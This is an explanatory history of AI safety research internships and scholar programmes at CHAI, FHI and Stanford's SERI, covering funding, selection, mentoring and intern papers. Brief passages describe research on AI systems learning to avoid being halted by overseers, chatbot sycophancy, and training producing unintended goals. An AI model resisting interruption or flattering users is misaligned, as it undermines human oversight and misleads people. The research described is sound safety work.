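# Research internships and scholar programmes at CHAI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative

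## How people entered AI safety research between 2016 and 2021

Between 2016 and 2021, three university groups paid students and early-career researchers to work on AI safety and other existential risks for periods ranging from a summer to two years: the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford, and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.

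Paid ways into this work were scarce. Nonprofits and volunteers also held short workshops outside the universities, and a newcomer might well try both.

### The field in 2016

Most of the work was theoretical. *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016), a guide from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, described it as a mixture of philosophy, mathematics and computer science. The aim was to keep an AI's goals in line with what people intend, even if the AI became far more intelligent than they are. No such AI existed, and the best-known system of the day was AlphaGo, which had just beaten one of the world's top players of the board game Go.

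*Safely Interruptible Agents* addressed one of the problems people chose to work on. Some AI systems learn by trial and error, repeating whatever earns a reward. If a human overseer keeps halting such a system, and each halt reduces its reward, it may learn to avoid being halted. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* (2016), Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind explored a method that lets an overseer interrupt certain systems repeatedly without the systems learning anything from the interruptions. Other researchers worked on strategy, such as whether AI developers should publish their methods openly or how states might avoid an arms race. Research on engineered pandemics and nuclear war took place alongside this work, sometimes in the same offices.

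Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours estimated in 2017 that fewer than 100 people in the world were working directly on making AI safe, and that global spending on it would be about $9 million that year. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Seb Farquhar, reports that in 2014 almost all the work took place at FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, which together spent $1.75 million. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had an explicit AI safety programme, and total spending was perhaps $6.6 million. MIRI accounted for over a quarter of that. The rest works out at an average of under $100,000 per organisation, or roughly one salary.

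Farquhar counted only groups described as working on AI safety, either by themselves or by others in the field. He left out computer scientists who studied, say, software verification for other reasons, and he called his estimates for companies very rough.

The field has grown a great deal since. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working* put it at about 400 people in January 2023, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. *How artificial intelligence could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), also from 80,000 Hours, gave a figure of a few thousand. A narrower count from September 2025, limited to staff at organisations that work on AI safety, found about 1,100 full-time equivalents. The definitions vary, but even this narrower count is more than ten times the estimate for 2017.

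### Why a first post was hard to get

MIRI, the largest technical group, had seven research fellows at the end of 2016. AI Impacts put DeepMind's safety group at three to four full-time equivalents, most of whom had only just arrived, and guessed at 0.5 to 1.5 for OpenAI and Google Brain. FHI had about 24 people, but that included associates and support staff, and some worked on biotechnology or long-range strategy. Other people worked unpaid. The Global Politics of AI Research Group, which Allan Dafoe of Yale and Carrick Flynn of FHI had set up, had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers.

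Wiblin described a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers, even though the field had few jobs. The likeliest explanation is that funding was available for people who could already do independent research, but hardly anyone was free to train others. Wiblin's rough test for technical work was whether a person could complete a PhD at one of the top 20 programmes in computer science or a similar subject, though he did not insist on the degree. People who passed that test still had to learn which problems were worth attempting, which is easier with a supervisor.

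Supervisors were scarce. Open Philanthropy (2016), which became the main funder of these programmes, knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic more focused on the risks of advanced AI than Stuart Russell at Berkeley. Several key researchers had moved from universities and nonprofits to DeepMind and OpenAI. Farquhar urged the field to develop more principal investigators, the academics who run research groups and take on students, and warned that slow hiring at the new centres would hold back spending. He also suggested that someone build a master's or doctoral course in strategy and policy, since the route into that work was even less clear than the route into technical research.

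Students writing a first AI safety paper could face reviewers who doubted that the subject was real, as many AI researchers did. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls practitioners who doubted that there was any science in AI safety, and says that FHI members began to publish at AI conferences partly in response. Sandberg worked at FHI for most of its life and admits that his account is not unbiased, but Wiblin, writing at the time, addressed a similar doubt. The concern was that if human-level AI was centuries away, its methods might look nothing like those of 2017, and early safety research would be wasted. Wiblin answered that computer scientists in surveys gave perhaps a 10% chance of human-level AI within 10 to 20 years, and that a solution might need several insights, each building on the one before.

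The field did not have much of a grant system either. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute issued the field's first formal request for research proposals only in 2015, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015).

### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

Many of the programmes' founders, funders and participants came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020) described the movement as favouring evidence over intuition or tradition and trying to steer college students towards careers with a large effect. This focus on students' careers gave the movement a lasting interest in internships and fellowships. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, then president of Stanford's effective altruism student group, told the newspaper how the movement's aims relate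 to extinction: people who want the future to go well have reason to prevent catastrophes that would end it or permanently ruin it.

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, shared much of this outlook. Its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. In 2016 it moved AI risk near the top of its priorities, as *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reported that year. It later funded all three university bodies.

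Open Philanthropy backed CHAI as much for recruitment as for research results. It expected an academic centre to make it much easier for curious researchers to learn about AI safety, discuss it and perhaps move into the field. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would establish the subject within machine learning. The foundation was unsure this would work, and recorded a 50% chance that, two years later, CHAI would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the foundation's technical advisers.

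### The three centres

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI, the oldest of the three, at Oxford in 2005. He brought in philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists to study large questions about humanity's future. AI safety became a major subject there while Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. According to Sandberg, the institute reached around 40 staff shortly before the pandemic. It closed on 16 April 2024.

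CHAI opened at Berkeley in August 2016 under Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Three other Berkeley professors joined him at the start, along with four from Cornell and the University of Michigan. Much of the centre's research begins from the idea that a machine should be uncertain about what people want and should learn it from how they behave. CHAI had no research scientist of its own until March 2018, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, so the earliest interns presumably relied on professors and graduate students for guidance.

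SERI began in May 2020 as a collaboration between faculty and students at Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. Its leaders were Stephen Luby, a professor in the medical school, and Paul Edwards, who directed the university's Science, Technology and Society programme. Luby is an epidemiologist, and Edwards had worked on climate change and on the role of computers in nuclear war; neither was an AI researcher by trade. SERI covered existential risk in general, including risk from AI.

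These differences limit how far the programmes can be compared. A CHAI intern joined a computer science group with a research agenda, while a Stanford undergraduate with a SERI stipend might spend the summer on nuclear policy. FHI was part of a philosophy faculty and had very broad research interests.

### University programmes and independent workshops

A university programme is an internship, fellowship or scholar post that a university centre runs. An independent workshop is a short training or research event that a nonprofit or volunteers run outside any university. One example is AI Safety Camp, where small teams of newcomers work on a research project.

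The likely advantages of a university centre are supervision by its staff researchers, a name that may help with later applications, and the company of other researchers. Sandberg describes FHI at its fullest as a place of crowded desks and standing-room meetings, where he often failed to reach his own office because a conversation stopped him on the way. But a university centre must follow its host's rules on hiring and spending. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit, was created partly for this reason, and it pays for staff, stipends and equipment on behalf of university groups. Workshops avoid those rules, but they last only a few days or weeks, and their organisers may have no post to offer anyone afterwards.

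The organisations in this field often shared events and people. In May and June 2016 FHI and MIRI jointly held a 22-day colloquium in Berkeley. FHI reported that more than fifty people from 25 institutions came, though only about fifteen were present at a typical session. Andrew Critch, CHAI's first research scientist, came from MIRI and had helped to launch both CHAI and BERI. Several organisations can claim to have started the career of someone who attended a workshop, then took an internship, then began a PhD.

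### From application to placement

Any programme of this sort has to recruit and select applicants, supervise those it admits, see that they produce some work, and help place them afterwards. The steps are the same for a weekend workshop and a two-year post, although a short event may do little to place people.

According to Sandberg, FHI's job advertisements drew great interest, but the institute often felt that the candidates were too focused on narrow topics. SERI's first summer programme shifted part of the work of selection onto applicants by requiring students to find their own mentor and write a project proposal before they applied. Students who could not interest a mentor were therefore never considered.

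Supervision in FHI's internship in AI safety and machine learning could lead to a paper. Owain Evans, a research fellow, managed the scheme in 2016, and David Abel was one of three research interns at the institute that year. Evans, Abel and two colleagues wrote a paper on how a human can guide a system that learns by trial and error, whatever the system's internal design. They presented it at a workshop at NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. A workshop paper carries less weight than one in the main programme, but an intern can list it on a CV and show it to employers or admissions committees.

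Outsiders notice the placement step, and it is easy to misread. A programme that admits only people who already have publications will probably see many of them go on to good posts, even if the supervision was poor. This is a selection effect, meaning that results differ because of who got in rather than what the programme did for them.

The question about retention is whether people who entered the field through a university were still in it some years later, and whether the university was part of the reason. People can stay in the field after leaving academia or the host centre, for example by moving from an internship at Berkeley to a safety team at DeepMind. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a recommendation written for donors, reported that CHAI alumni had taken positions at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and DeepMind. It gave no total, did not separate interns from doctoral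 students, and did not estimate how many would have reached the same places without CHAI.

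## The CHAI internship at Berkeley

CHAI took its first interns in 2017. An intern works for three or four months on one research project, under a mentor who is usually a PhD student or a postdoctoral researcher, and aims to produce a paper for a workshop or conference. The basic format has stayed the same, although CHAI has changed how it selects interns and ran the programme online in 2020 and 2021.

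### Applications and matching

In *CHCAI MIRI research internship in AI safety*, an early joint call for applicants, CHAI and MIRI described the programme as new and somewhat experimental. Applicants sent a CV, a piece of technical writing of which they were the main author, and a one- or two-page research proposal. The proposal was meant to show that they could suggest concrete ways to make progress on a problem, and did not commit them to a project. The two organisations expected most successful applicants to have or be working towards a PhD, or to be exceptional undergraduates or master's students with concrete evidence of research ability, such as publications. Supervisors would guide the research but not teach the material.

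CHAI later opened the internship to people with less experience. For the 2021 round, CHAI (2020) asked for a background in mathematics and computer science. Machine learning research experience was a strong advantage but not required, and the centre invited undergraduates and professional software engineers, as well as PhD students, to apply.

By the round that closed in November 2023, selection had four stages. Applicants sent a CV, an academic transcript and either a cover letter or a research proposal. CHAI assessed these for motivation, research potential, grades, experience and programming ability. Applicants who passed this review took an online programming test, and mentors then interviewed those who interested them. Each offer came from a particular mentor, and applicants with several offers chose between the mentors. Offers went out in early to mid-February for internships that typically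 began in April or May.

Most interns had no specific project in mind when they started. CHAI used their cover letters to help match them with mentors who already had ideas suited to their skills. Applicants with their own plan could send a proposal instead. A ready-made project saves a newcomer time but gives less practice in choosing a problem. Interns may still have learned some of how to do this from the people around them. CHAI's *Congratulations to Our 2017/2018 Intern Cohort!* (2019) opens with a testimonial from Matthew Rahtz, one of the early interns, who said that he left with a very different view of what research is valuable.

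CHAI recruited interns partly by word of mouth, its assistant director wrote two days before the deadline for the 2020 round (martinfukui, 2019, *CHAI Internship applications are due by 12/15*). Some of that word may have spread through effective altruism groups, since four of the thirteen interns of 2021 had helped to run such groups, according to the biographies in CHAI's *Our People*. Interns like these were probably leaning towards AI safety before they applied, so their later work in the field is weak evidence that the internship drew them in.

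### Why PhD students did most of the mentoring

The most likely reason is a shortage of professors. According to the *CHAI 2020 Progress Report* (Russell, 2020), the centre had nine faculty investigators, spread over several universities, and they already had roughly 25 PhD students to advise. A PhD student is also closer to the daily work of coding and running experiments, where a new intern is most likely to get stuck.

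Mentoring was also part of the PhD students' training. They helped select interns and then supervised them, and Russell reports that mentors consistently found this useful for learning to manage people and for advancing their research. A centre's report on its own work will tend to be favourable, but mentors co-authored the papers that came out of the 2020 internships, which supports the claim about research.

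A PhD student who stays for about five years can also hand a project from one intern to the next, which would be hard to do in a short workshop. Shlomi Hod worked with the PhD student Daniel Filan on making neural networks easier to interpret. Stephen Casper joined Filan's project in 2020, and Neel Nanda worked on it in 2021. Another PhD student, Adam Gleave, supervised Sergei Volodin in 2020 on defences against adversarial policies, which are opponents trained to make an AI system fail, often through behaviour that looks random. Pavel Czempin continued that work with Gleave the following year.

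### Cohort sizes and pay

CHAI named nine interns for 2017 and 2018 together. It had eight in summer 2020 and thirteen in 2021, for a total of thirty over those four years, an average of 7.5 a year.

The number of interns in 2021 is often given as sixteen because CHAI (2021) announced them together with three collaborators: Joar Skalse of Oxford, Oliver Richardson of Cornell, and Antoni Lorente of King's College London and the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona. The 2021 cohort was the largest CHAI had taken.

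The early joint call promised to cover basic living expenses and offered help finding housing. In the round that closed in November 2023, CHAI advertised $5,000 a month for interns in Berkeley and $3,500 for remote interns. At the higher rate, a 12- to 16-week internship pays roughly $14,000 to $18,000. Some of the money comes from outside the university, as Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI Internships* describes.

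### Formal training

Russell lists four kinds of formal training that were open to every student at CHAI, including interns:

- Advice from Russell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel, Andrew Critch, other affiliated faculty, or CHAI's graduate students.
- Two weekly seminars, one technical and one interdisciplinary. Speakers came from other universities and from organisations such as FHI and OpenAI.
- Graduate courses on CHAI's subject, which students could take or help to teach. There had been three by 2020: one on human-compatible AI, one on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence, and one on the foundations of beneficial AI, which Russell taught with two philosophers and an economist.
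- Selecting and mentoring interns.

A summer intern could probably use only half of this list, because the courses ran in spring and autumn and mentoring interns was a job for graduate students. That left advice, seminars, social lunches and CHAI's annual workshop. The workshop gave interns a chance to meet researchers from outside Berkeley. It grew from 30 participants in 2017 to 150 in 2020, when it was held online.

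### The eight interns of summer 2020

The projects in the table come from CHAI's *Summer 2020 Interns* (2020). The papers come from the publication list for July 2020 to December 2021 in Russell's *CHAI 2022 Progress Report* (2022).

| Intern | Background | Mentor | Project | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Michaud | Undergraduate, Berkeley | Adam Gleave | Interpreting learned reward functions | NeurIPS 2020 workshop |
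| Stephen Casper | Undergraduate, Harvard | Daniel Filan | Clusters in neural networks | Preprint, March 2021 |
| Charlotte Roman | PhD student, Warwick | Michael Dennis | Detecting and resisting exploitation among several learning systems | AAMAS 2021 |
| Johannes Treutlein | Incoming master's student, Toronto | Michael Dennis and Jakob Foerster | Learning among several systems | ICML 2021 |
| Cynthia Chen | Undergraduate, Hong Kong | Sam Toyer and Scott Emmons | Causal methods for learning by imitation | NeurIPS 2021 |
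| Harry Giles | Mathematics graduate who had worked in finance | Lawrence Chan | Theory behind a common model of imperfect human choices | None listed |
| Michael McDonald | Incoming master's student, Berkeley | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Learning by imitation in tasks with several goals | None listed |
| Sergei Volodin | Master's student, Lausanne | Adam Gleave | Defences against adversarial policies | None listed |

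Five of the eight projects led to a paper. CHAI's list may be incomplete, so the other three interns may also have published work. NeurIPS is the current name of NIPS, ICML is another leading machine learning conference, and AAMAS is the main conference on systems of several interacting agents.

Roman's project concerned situations in which everyone gains from cooperation but each party is tempted to exploit the others. An AI system in such a situation is easy to exploit if it cooperates too readily, but misses the gains if it never takes a risk. She looked for beliefs that would be safe for a system to hold and still encourage it to cooperate. She co-wrote the resulting paper, *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, with Dennis, Critch and Russell.

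Treutlein's paper was about zero-shot coordination, in which separately trained systems have to work together the first time they are paired. Chen's project appears to have changed. CHAI announced it as work on causality, but her biography describes research on how imitation learners represent what they observe, which is also the subject of the NeurIPS paper. That paper lists its first author as Xin Chen, who is almost certainly the same person, since Toyer and Emmons are among the co-authors.

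Only Michaud's paper came out in the same year as the internship. Chen's appeared at a conference more than a year after she started. Three or four months may be enough for a workshop paper, but a conference paper usually requires the intern and the mentor to keep working together afterwards, and the stipend presumably does not cover that time.

### Michaud's paper on learned rewards

Some AI systems learn by trial and error, guided by a reward, which is a numerical score for their behaviour. For many tasks, nobody can write down a rule that gives the right score. Engineers can instead train a program, called a learned reward function, to predict the score from what people do or say they prefer. If this function gets people's preferences wrong, a system that learns from it will pursue the wrong goal. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) looked for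 ways to catch such errors by examining the function directly.

They used saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect a program's output. The learned reward functions often worked in surprising ways and depended on incidental features of the training environment. Suppose, for example, that a robot must reach a target that always stands beside a red wall. The learned reward function might give high scores for being near anything red, and its scores would look correct until someone moved the target away from the wall.

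Michaud and colleagues also found that saliency methods often highlighted changes in the reward that did not matter. A reward can rise or fall without affecting which action is best, so a method that explains a system's actions well may mislead researchers when they apply it to rewards. They suggested that reward functions might need significantly different methods.

Later CHAI interns followed this up. Erik Jenner, who joined in 2021, worked with Gleave on making reward functions easier to interpret. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) explores one method, processing a reward function before trying to interpret it. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) also examines the unreliability of learned rewards.

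The problem became more practical when companies began to train chatbots on human ratings, a form of reward learning. Henry Papadatos, a more recent intern, and the PhD student Rachel Freedman wrote a workshop paper on sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear. According to CHAI's summary, the paper offers a way to reduce unwanted behaviour that training on human feedback does not sufficiently discourage. Michaud's project had successors at CHAI, but its influence on the companies that train chatbots is much harder to establish.

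### Casper's paper on clusters

Casper joined a project that had already produced a paper, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). A neural network might be easier to understand if its units fell into groups, with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between them. To look for such groups, the researchers trained networks to recognise images, removed up to 90% of the connections, and measured how cleanly what was left divided into four groups. For comparison, they made 320 random versions by shuffling the connection strengths within each layer.

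The trained networks often divided more cleanly than all 320 shuffled versions, but of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, five divided less cleanly than all of their shuffled versions. The networks were also still fairly monolithic in absolute terms, so the title's "surprisingly modular" is true only relative to the shuffled versions.

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues extended the tests to well-known image networks trained by other researchers. They again found that trained networks were often more clusterable than networks with random starting values, and they tried two ways of training a network to form clearer groups. They hoped this would help engineers understand networks, but that depends on whether each group does a distinct job that a person would recognise. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025),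 a study of what makes a good explanation of a network's inner workings, cites the paper, which shows that researchers still know it but not that anyone uses the method.

### Remote work, mentors' time and few places

Applications for 2020 closed before the pandemic, and CHAI then had to mentor all eight interns online. It did the same in 2021. Interns at home in places like Lausanne or Hong Kong would have had much less of CHAI's informal side, which may have been the most valuable part of the programme. CHAI's graduate students told the centre that this side mattered even more to them than the formal training. They mentioned students mentoring one another, contact with researchers across the Berkeley AI Research Lab (where CHAI had its offices), and the chance to disagree productively.

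Ten of the thirteen interns in 2021 came from universities outside the United States, and because the work was remote, they could start without a visa or a room in Berkeley. This may help explain how CHAI could take its largest cohort that year. The publication record of the 2020 interns suggests that interns could produce papers while supervised by video call.

Mentors' time limited how far the programme could grow, and some mentors took on many more people than others. In 2020 Gleave and Dennis each had two interns. In 2021 six of the cohort's sixteen people, four interns and two of the three collaborators, worked with Gleave, who was still a PhD student. If a mentor like this graduates or has a busy year, the programme can lose several places at once.

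A strong candidate could pass the programming test and still receive no offer if their interests didn't match any mentor's project that year. CHAI had seven or eight places in a typical year, which left little room to take someone on in the hope of finding them a project later.

### The internship in 2025 and 2026

Applications for 2026 closed on 5 October 2025. According to *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, a listing on an effective altruism website, the internship lasts 12 to 16 weeks with a flexible start date. CHAI prefers interns to come to Berkeley but will accept remote ones. The pay, $5,000 or $3,500 a month, is the same as in the round that closed in November 2023, so inflation has reduced its value.

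The listing also says that most projects lead to a workshop paper with the intern as first author. An AI system wrote the text, and the website includes a request to report inconsistencies, so the claim needs outside support. Tianyi Qiu, a CHAI intern, had a paper accepted at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, and Papadatos's paper with Freedman also appeared at one. These examples give the claim a little support, but they do not show how many projects ended without a paper.

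CHAI describes its tentative list of mentors as seven people but profiles ten. They are mostly PhD students and postdocs. Jonathan Stray, the one senior scientist, studies how search engines, chatbots and social media choose what to show people. Ben Plaut wants to train AI systems to recognise unfamiliar situations and then ask for help or hold back. Julian Yocum, a former intern, works on interpretability. Sidhika Balachandar works on fairness and missing data in healthcare, which is further from AI safety in the usual sense. An intern's subject therefore depends a good deal on which mentor makes the offer.

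CHAI has run a separate policy internship. For 2024, it offered $5,000 a month for 12 to 16 weeks in Berkeley and invited students of political science and public policy as well as computer science.

One applicant for summer 2026, who blogs as yeedrag, spent about an hour on the form and two on the programming test, and CHAI asked for no references. yeedrag spent around 22 hours applying to MATS, a large independent research programme in AI safety. CHAI's test offered a choice of three problems, and yeedrag got full marks for programming a variant of byte-pair encoding, a method of breaking text into the short pieces that language models process. The form and test cannot show much about a person's ability to do research, so the mentors' interviews presumably matter a great deal.

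CHAI accidentally sent every applicant the email for the second stage. An hour later it sent rejections to those who had not got through, and a week after that it sent them a second rejection. Some people were upset, and yeedrag thought CHAI could have handled it better. At the time of the post, yeedrag was still waiting for an invitation to the next round and had accepted a place on another programme.

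## The Research Scholars Programme at the Future of Humanity Institute

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at the Future of Humanity Institute, founded the Research Scholars Programme in 2018 and directed it. Scholars chose their own questions, whereas CHAI's interns usually spent a few months on a mentor's idea. They had two-year contracts, with salaries that depended on their experience. The institute's *Research Scholars Programme*, a web page for applicants, describes the post as somewhere between a research degree, a residency and a research fellowship.

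In 2020 FHI also took over a summer fellowship, a much shorter scheme that some of the scholars helped to run.

### Macrostrategy

FHI used the term "macrostrategy" for the study of which actions matter most for the long-term future and how to work this out. It covers broad questions, such as which technologies are most likely to transform the world within a few decades, or what will determine which of humanity's possible futures comes about.

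FHI wanted scholars to choose their projects with the long-term consequences in mind, but they did not have to study macrostrategy itself. AI safety was one of several subjects they could work on. A doctor, for example, could have compared the risk from engineered pandemics with the risk from AI, decided that she could do more about pandemics, and spent a year on vaccine policy. Scholars could also advise a government, write software or run workshops, although all of them had to do some research.

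### Why Cotton-Barratt left scholars free to choose

Few people wrote a PhD on the subjects that FHI studied. Newcomers therefore lacked research experience and struggled to get research jobs without it, as Cotton-Barratt explained in *Owen Cotton-Barratt on why daring scientists should have to get liability insurance* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview from a few months before the programme began. In *Owen Cotton-Barratt on epistemic systems & layers of defence* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he said that most of his colleagues had done a PhD on something fairly unrelated and switched afterwards.

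He thought it better to explore before the PhD. A student who starts one straight after a first degree may have to choose a narrow topic before knowing whether it is the right one. Exploring afterwards is a disadvantage in the academic job market, because employers often judge people on how much they have done since their doctorate. Two paid years beforehand would let someone compare several subjects and then find a supervisor for the one that seemed most valuable. The programme also took people later in their careers who wanted to change direction, including a physicist who had finished a postdoc and a medical doctor.

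These arguments support giving people time, but a supervisor could still assign their projects. In *AMA* (short for "ask me anything"), a question-and-answer session on an effective altruism website in September 2020, Cotton-Barratt (2020) made a clearer case for letting scholars choose. Cotton-Barratt argued that the main shortage was of people who are good at working out what to do when the possibilities are almost endless. Researchers need this skill, and so do people who give out grants or set an organisation's strategy. A scholar who receives a ready-made project gets little practice at it.

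Cotton-Barratt also trusted researchers' sense of what is interesting. He said in 2018 that good researchers often avoid a dead end because it bores them, before they can explain what is wrong with it. This sense probably improves with experience, which many of the scholars did not have. He relied on conversation to make up for that, since scholars would work among people with similar aims who could point out their mistakes. He said a master's degree usually offers more teaching but a narrower subject and less contact with such people.

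The plan also depended on having enough time before advanced AI arrived. When asked which timescale for AI the programme had in mind, Cotton-Barratt chose "next generation", or about 40 years, with about 15 years as a significant secondary target. If advanced AI is 40 years away, a scholar can explore for two years, take a PhD and still have most of a career left to work on the problem. If it is only a few years away, as he had pointed out in 2018, even a master's degree followed by a PhD is too slow.

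Employers in biosecurity, the work of preventing dangerous outbreaks, care more about formal qualifications than those in FHI's other subjects. Cotton-Barratt agreed that this counted against the programme for people planning to work in the field, but he did not think it decisive, since a scholar could do a PhD before or after the programme.

### Applications and selection

FHI advertised a research scholar post for people without much research experience and a senior post, with much the same work, for people who had, for example, a PhD. In the 2020 round, applicants sent a CV, a covering letter, the names of two referees and a research statement of 1,000 to 1,500 words. The statement first listed concrete questions the applicant was curious about and projects that might be valuable for the world. It then described two possible projects in about 350 words each, including the applicant's biggest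 concerns about each idea. FHI did not hold successful applicants to these proposals. Longlisted applicants did a trial task, and shortlisted applicants had an interview.

FHI's application form tested judgement about what is worth doing, whereas CHAI tested its applicants' programming. The FHI programme was supposed to develop that same judgement, so it is hard to separate what the scholars learned there from what they could already do when they arrived.

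The Future of Humanity Institute advertised around six places for 2018, and nine of about 150 applicants (6%) started. The next year, ten of about 250 (4%) did. The figures for both rounds come from the discussion beneath *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*, an August 2020 post by Rose Hadshar, the programme's project manager. Hadshar counted only people who started, and a few others had turned down an offer, so the offer rate was slightly higher. The institute planned to take about eight more people in a third round starting in spring 2021, though a hiring freeze later ended recruitment.

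According to Hadshar, otherwise qualified applicants tended to fail in one of two ways. Some described the value of their ideas too narrowly and neglected the long term. Others seemed overconfident and left out the likely obstacles.

One of the selectors recalled, without checking, that just under half of the successful applicants had been strangers to everyone on the committee before they applied, and that about half of the rest had had a single conversation with that selector. This leaves roughly a quarter who had had more contact.

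A member of the first cohort gave a similar account. This scholar had worked for an effective altruism organisation in Berlin since 2016 and had been to several of the movement's conferences, but knew none of the other eight scholars even moderately well and had never heard of four of them. The scholar was pleasantly surprised, having thought the movement too insular. The selectors evidently did not reserve places for their friends, but they may still have recruited mainly people who were already interested in the field, as this scholar was.

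The University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme* offered up to eight scholarships to students starting a DPhil (Oxford's PhD) in 2019. The scholarships included full funding, a desk at FHI and the chance to take part in the Research Scholars Programme.

### What FHI provided over the two years

FHI added structure as it went along. Koehler and colleagues recorded their interview in February 2020, when the first scholars had been there for about 16 months. By then scholars had complained that they wanted more structure for some of their work, and Cotton-Barratt had come to think that they were right. Later that year the main supports were these:

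- Project cycles. Four times a year, a scholar could pick a self-contained project and work on it for six weeks under a supervisor. The cycles were optional, and a scholar who did all four would have spent 24 weeks of the year on them.
- A personal adviser, who met the scholar every fortnight to discuss plans and give feedback.
- Quarterly reviews of the scholar's work, with an advisory board whose members the scholar chose.
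- A major project in the second year, which lasted three to six months and was supposed to produce something tangible and useful.

A scholar could try several subjects in the first year, discuss with the board which had gone best, and spend a long stretch of the second year on that one. Letting scholars choose their own boards made the advice more likely to suit them, but it probably also let those who wanted an easy review get one.

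The programme also offered weekly check-ins, fortnightly seminars on work in progress, occasional retreats and money for research trips. FHI expected scholars to get more from their surroundings than from any of this. It shared its office and daily lunches with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports the movement, and with two other organisations. FHI thought scholars generally needed less structure over time, and was usually happy for them to leave early for a better opportunity.

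### What the scholars worked on

Scholars helped write *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). The paper is about the possibility that training will produce an AI system with a different goal from the one its designers trained it for. Other scholars wrote about moral uncertainty, biological weapons and early warning signs of dangerous progress in AI.

During the pandemic, several scholars turned from research on the long-term future to COVID-19. Scholars co-wrote a study in *Science* that compared how restrictions affected the spread of the disease in 41 countries, and some advised the Czech and British governments on their response. Scholars also advised the Mexican government on its AI strategy, built a public forecasting website and ran summer schools.

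The Future of Humanity Institute compiled this list itself from work it was proud of. Many of the papers have several authors, and the one in *Science* has more than fifteen, so it is hard to tell how much the scholars contributed. The list still shows how widely they interpreted their freedom. A programme with assigned projects in AI safety would presumably have produced more on AI safety and nothing on COVID-19. The first ten scholars left in autumn 2020, most of them for research posts or further degrees.

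### The scholars' own accounts

About 11 of the 19 scholars answered Hadshar's questions for *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*. She left out some questions, lightly edited the answers, and warned that the sample probably wasn't representative. The post was for people thinking of applying, and the scholars were writing to a manager of their programme. Both would encourage praise, so the scholars' complaints are more informative than their praise.

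Scholars liked the freedom most. One called the programme the best career decision they could have made at the time, because it gave them money, an institution and a community while they got established in a new field. Others mentioned the people they had met, the conversations at lunch, and time to look after their health. One scholar found it somewhat ironic that the programme had done more for their personal growth and "soft skills" than for their career or their effect on the world.

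The same freedom caused many of the scholars' difficulties. One scholar had written a master's thesis in mathematics with barely any supervision and expected to manage well. But for the thesis, the supervisor had named the theorem to prove, a proof was either valid or not, and peers could help judge the work. At FHI the scholar could use any method from any discipline, and often could not tell whether a paper was good or whether the work was going at a reasonable pace. Others also mentioned the lack of oversight. One scholar, however, felt that there were too many talks and seminars, especially in the first year, and got less done as a result.

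Several scholars felt isolated. Two missed working in a team, and one of them found Oxford a bit isolating. One of the programme's few philosophers wanted more senior people who could give guidance in philosophy. A scholar from another discipline sometimes felt the same about their own field, and expected this to be common among people who wanted to go deeply into a narrow area. Another had given fewer talks and attended fewer conferences at FHI than in the previous two years at a different effective altruism organisation, because FHI gave scholars little reason to deal with the outside world.

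### Whether the freedom was worth it

FHI could address the lack of structure. Project cycles and fortnightly meetings help people who don't know how to plan the next month, and some of the scholars who complained may have been remembering the programme before FHI improved the cycles and meetings.

The lack of senior guidance was a harder problem. A personal adviser who doesn't know the literature can ask a philosopher sensible questions about her plans, but can't tell her whether her argument is new. FHI had few staff, spread across many disciplines, so a scholar might easily find nobody senior in their own. Oxford had plenty of such people, but scholars were not entitled to their time just because they belonged to the university. Cotton-Barratt said that scholars could generally attend lectures, without credit, but could not count on joining the accompanying classes.

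FHI knew about this drawback and told applicants that someone with a clear idea of what to work on might do better to start working with experts in the subject right away, for instance by taking a PhD. The scholars' accounts fit that advice. The programme seems to have suited people who were still choosing between fields better than people who had already chosen and needed to improve at the work.

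Even if most scholars enjoyed the programme, it could have led them to achieve less on average. Cotton-Barratt suggested that the scholars might be doing fairly good things but might have done more if they had never joined, perhaps because ordinary academic pressure is surprisingly good for motivation, or because FHI was fostering a community that was too inward-looking. The scholars' answers contain hints of both problems. The mathematician missed having goals set by someone else, and another scholar was giving fewer talks than before. Cotton-Barratt thought success would be a stream of major new projects that scholars had started because they had had time to think.

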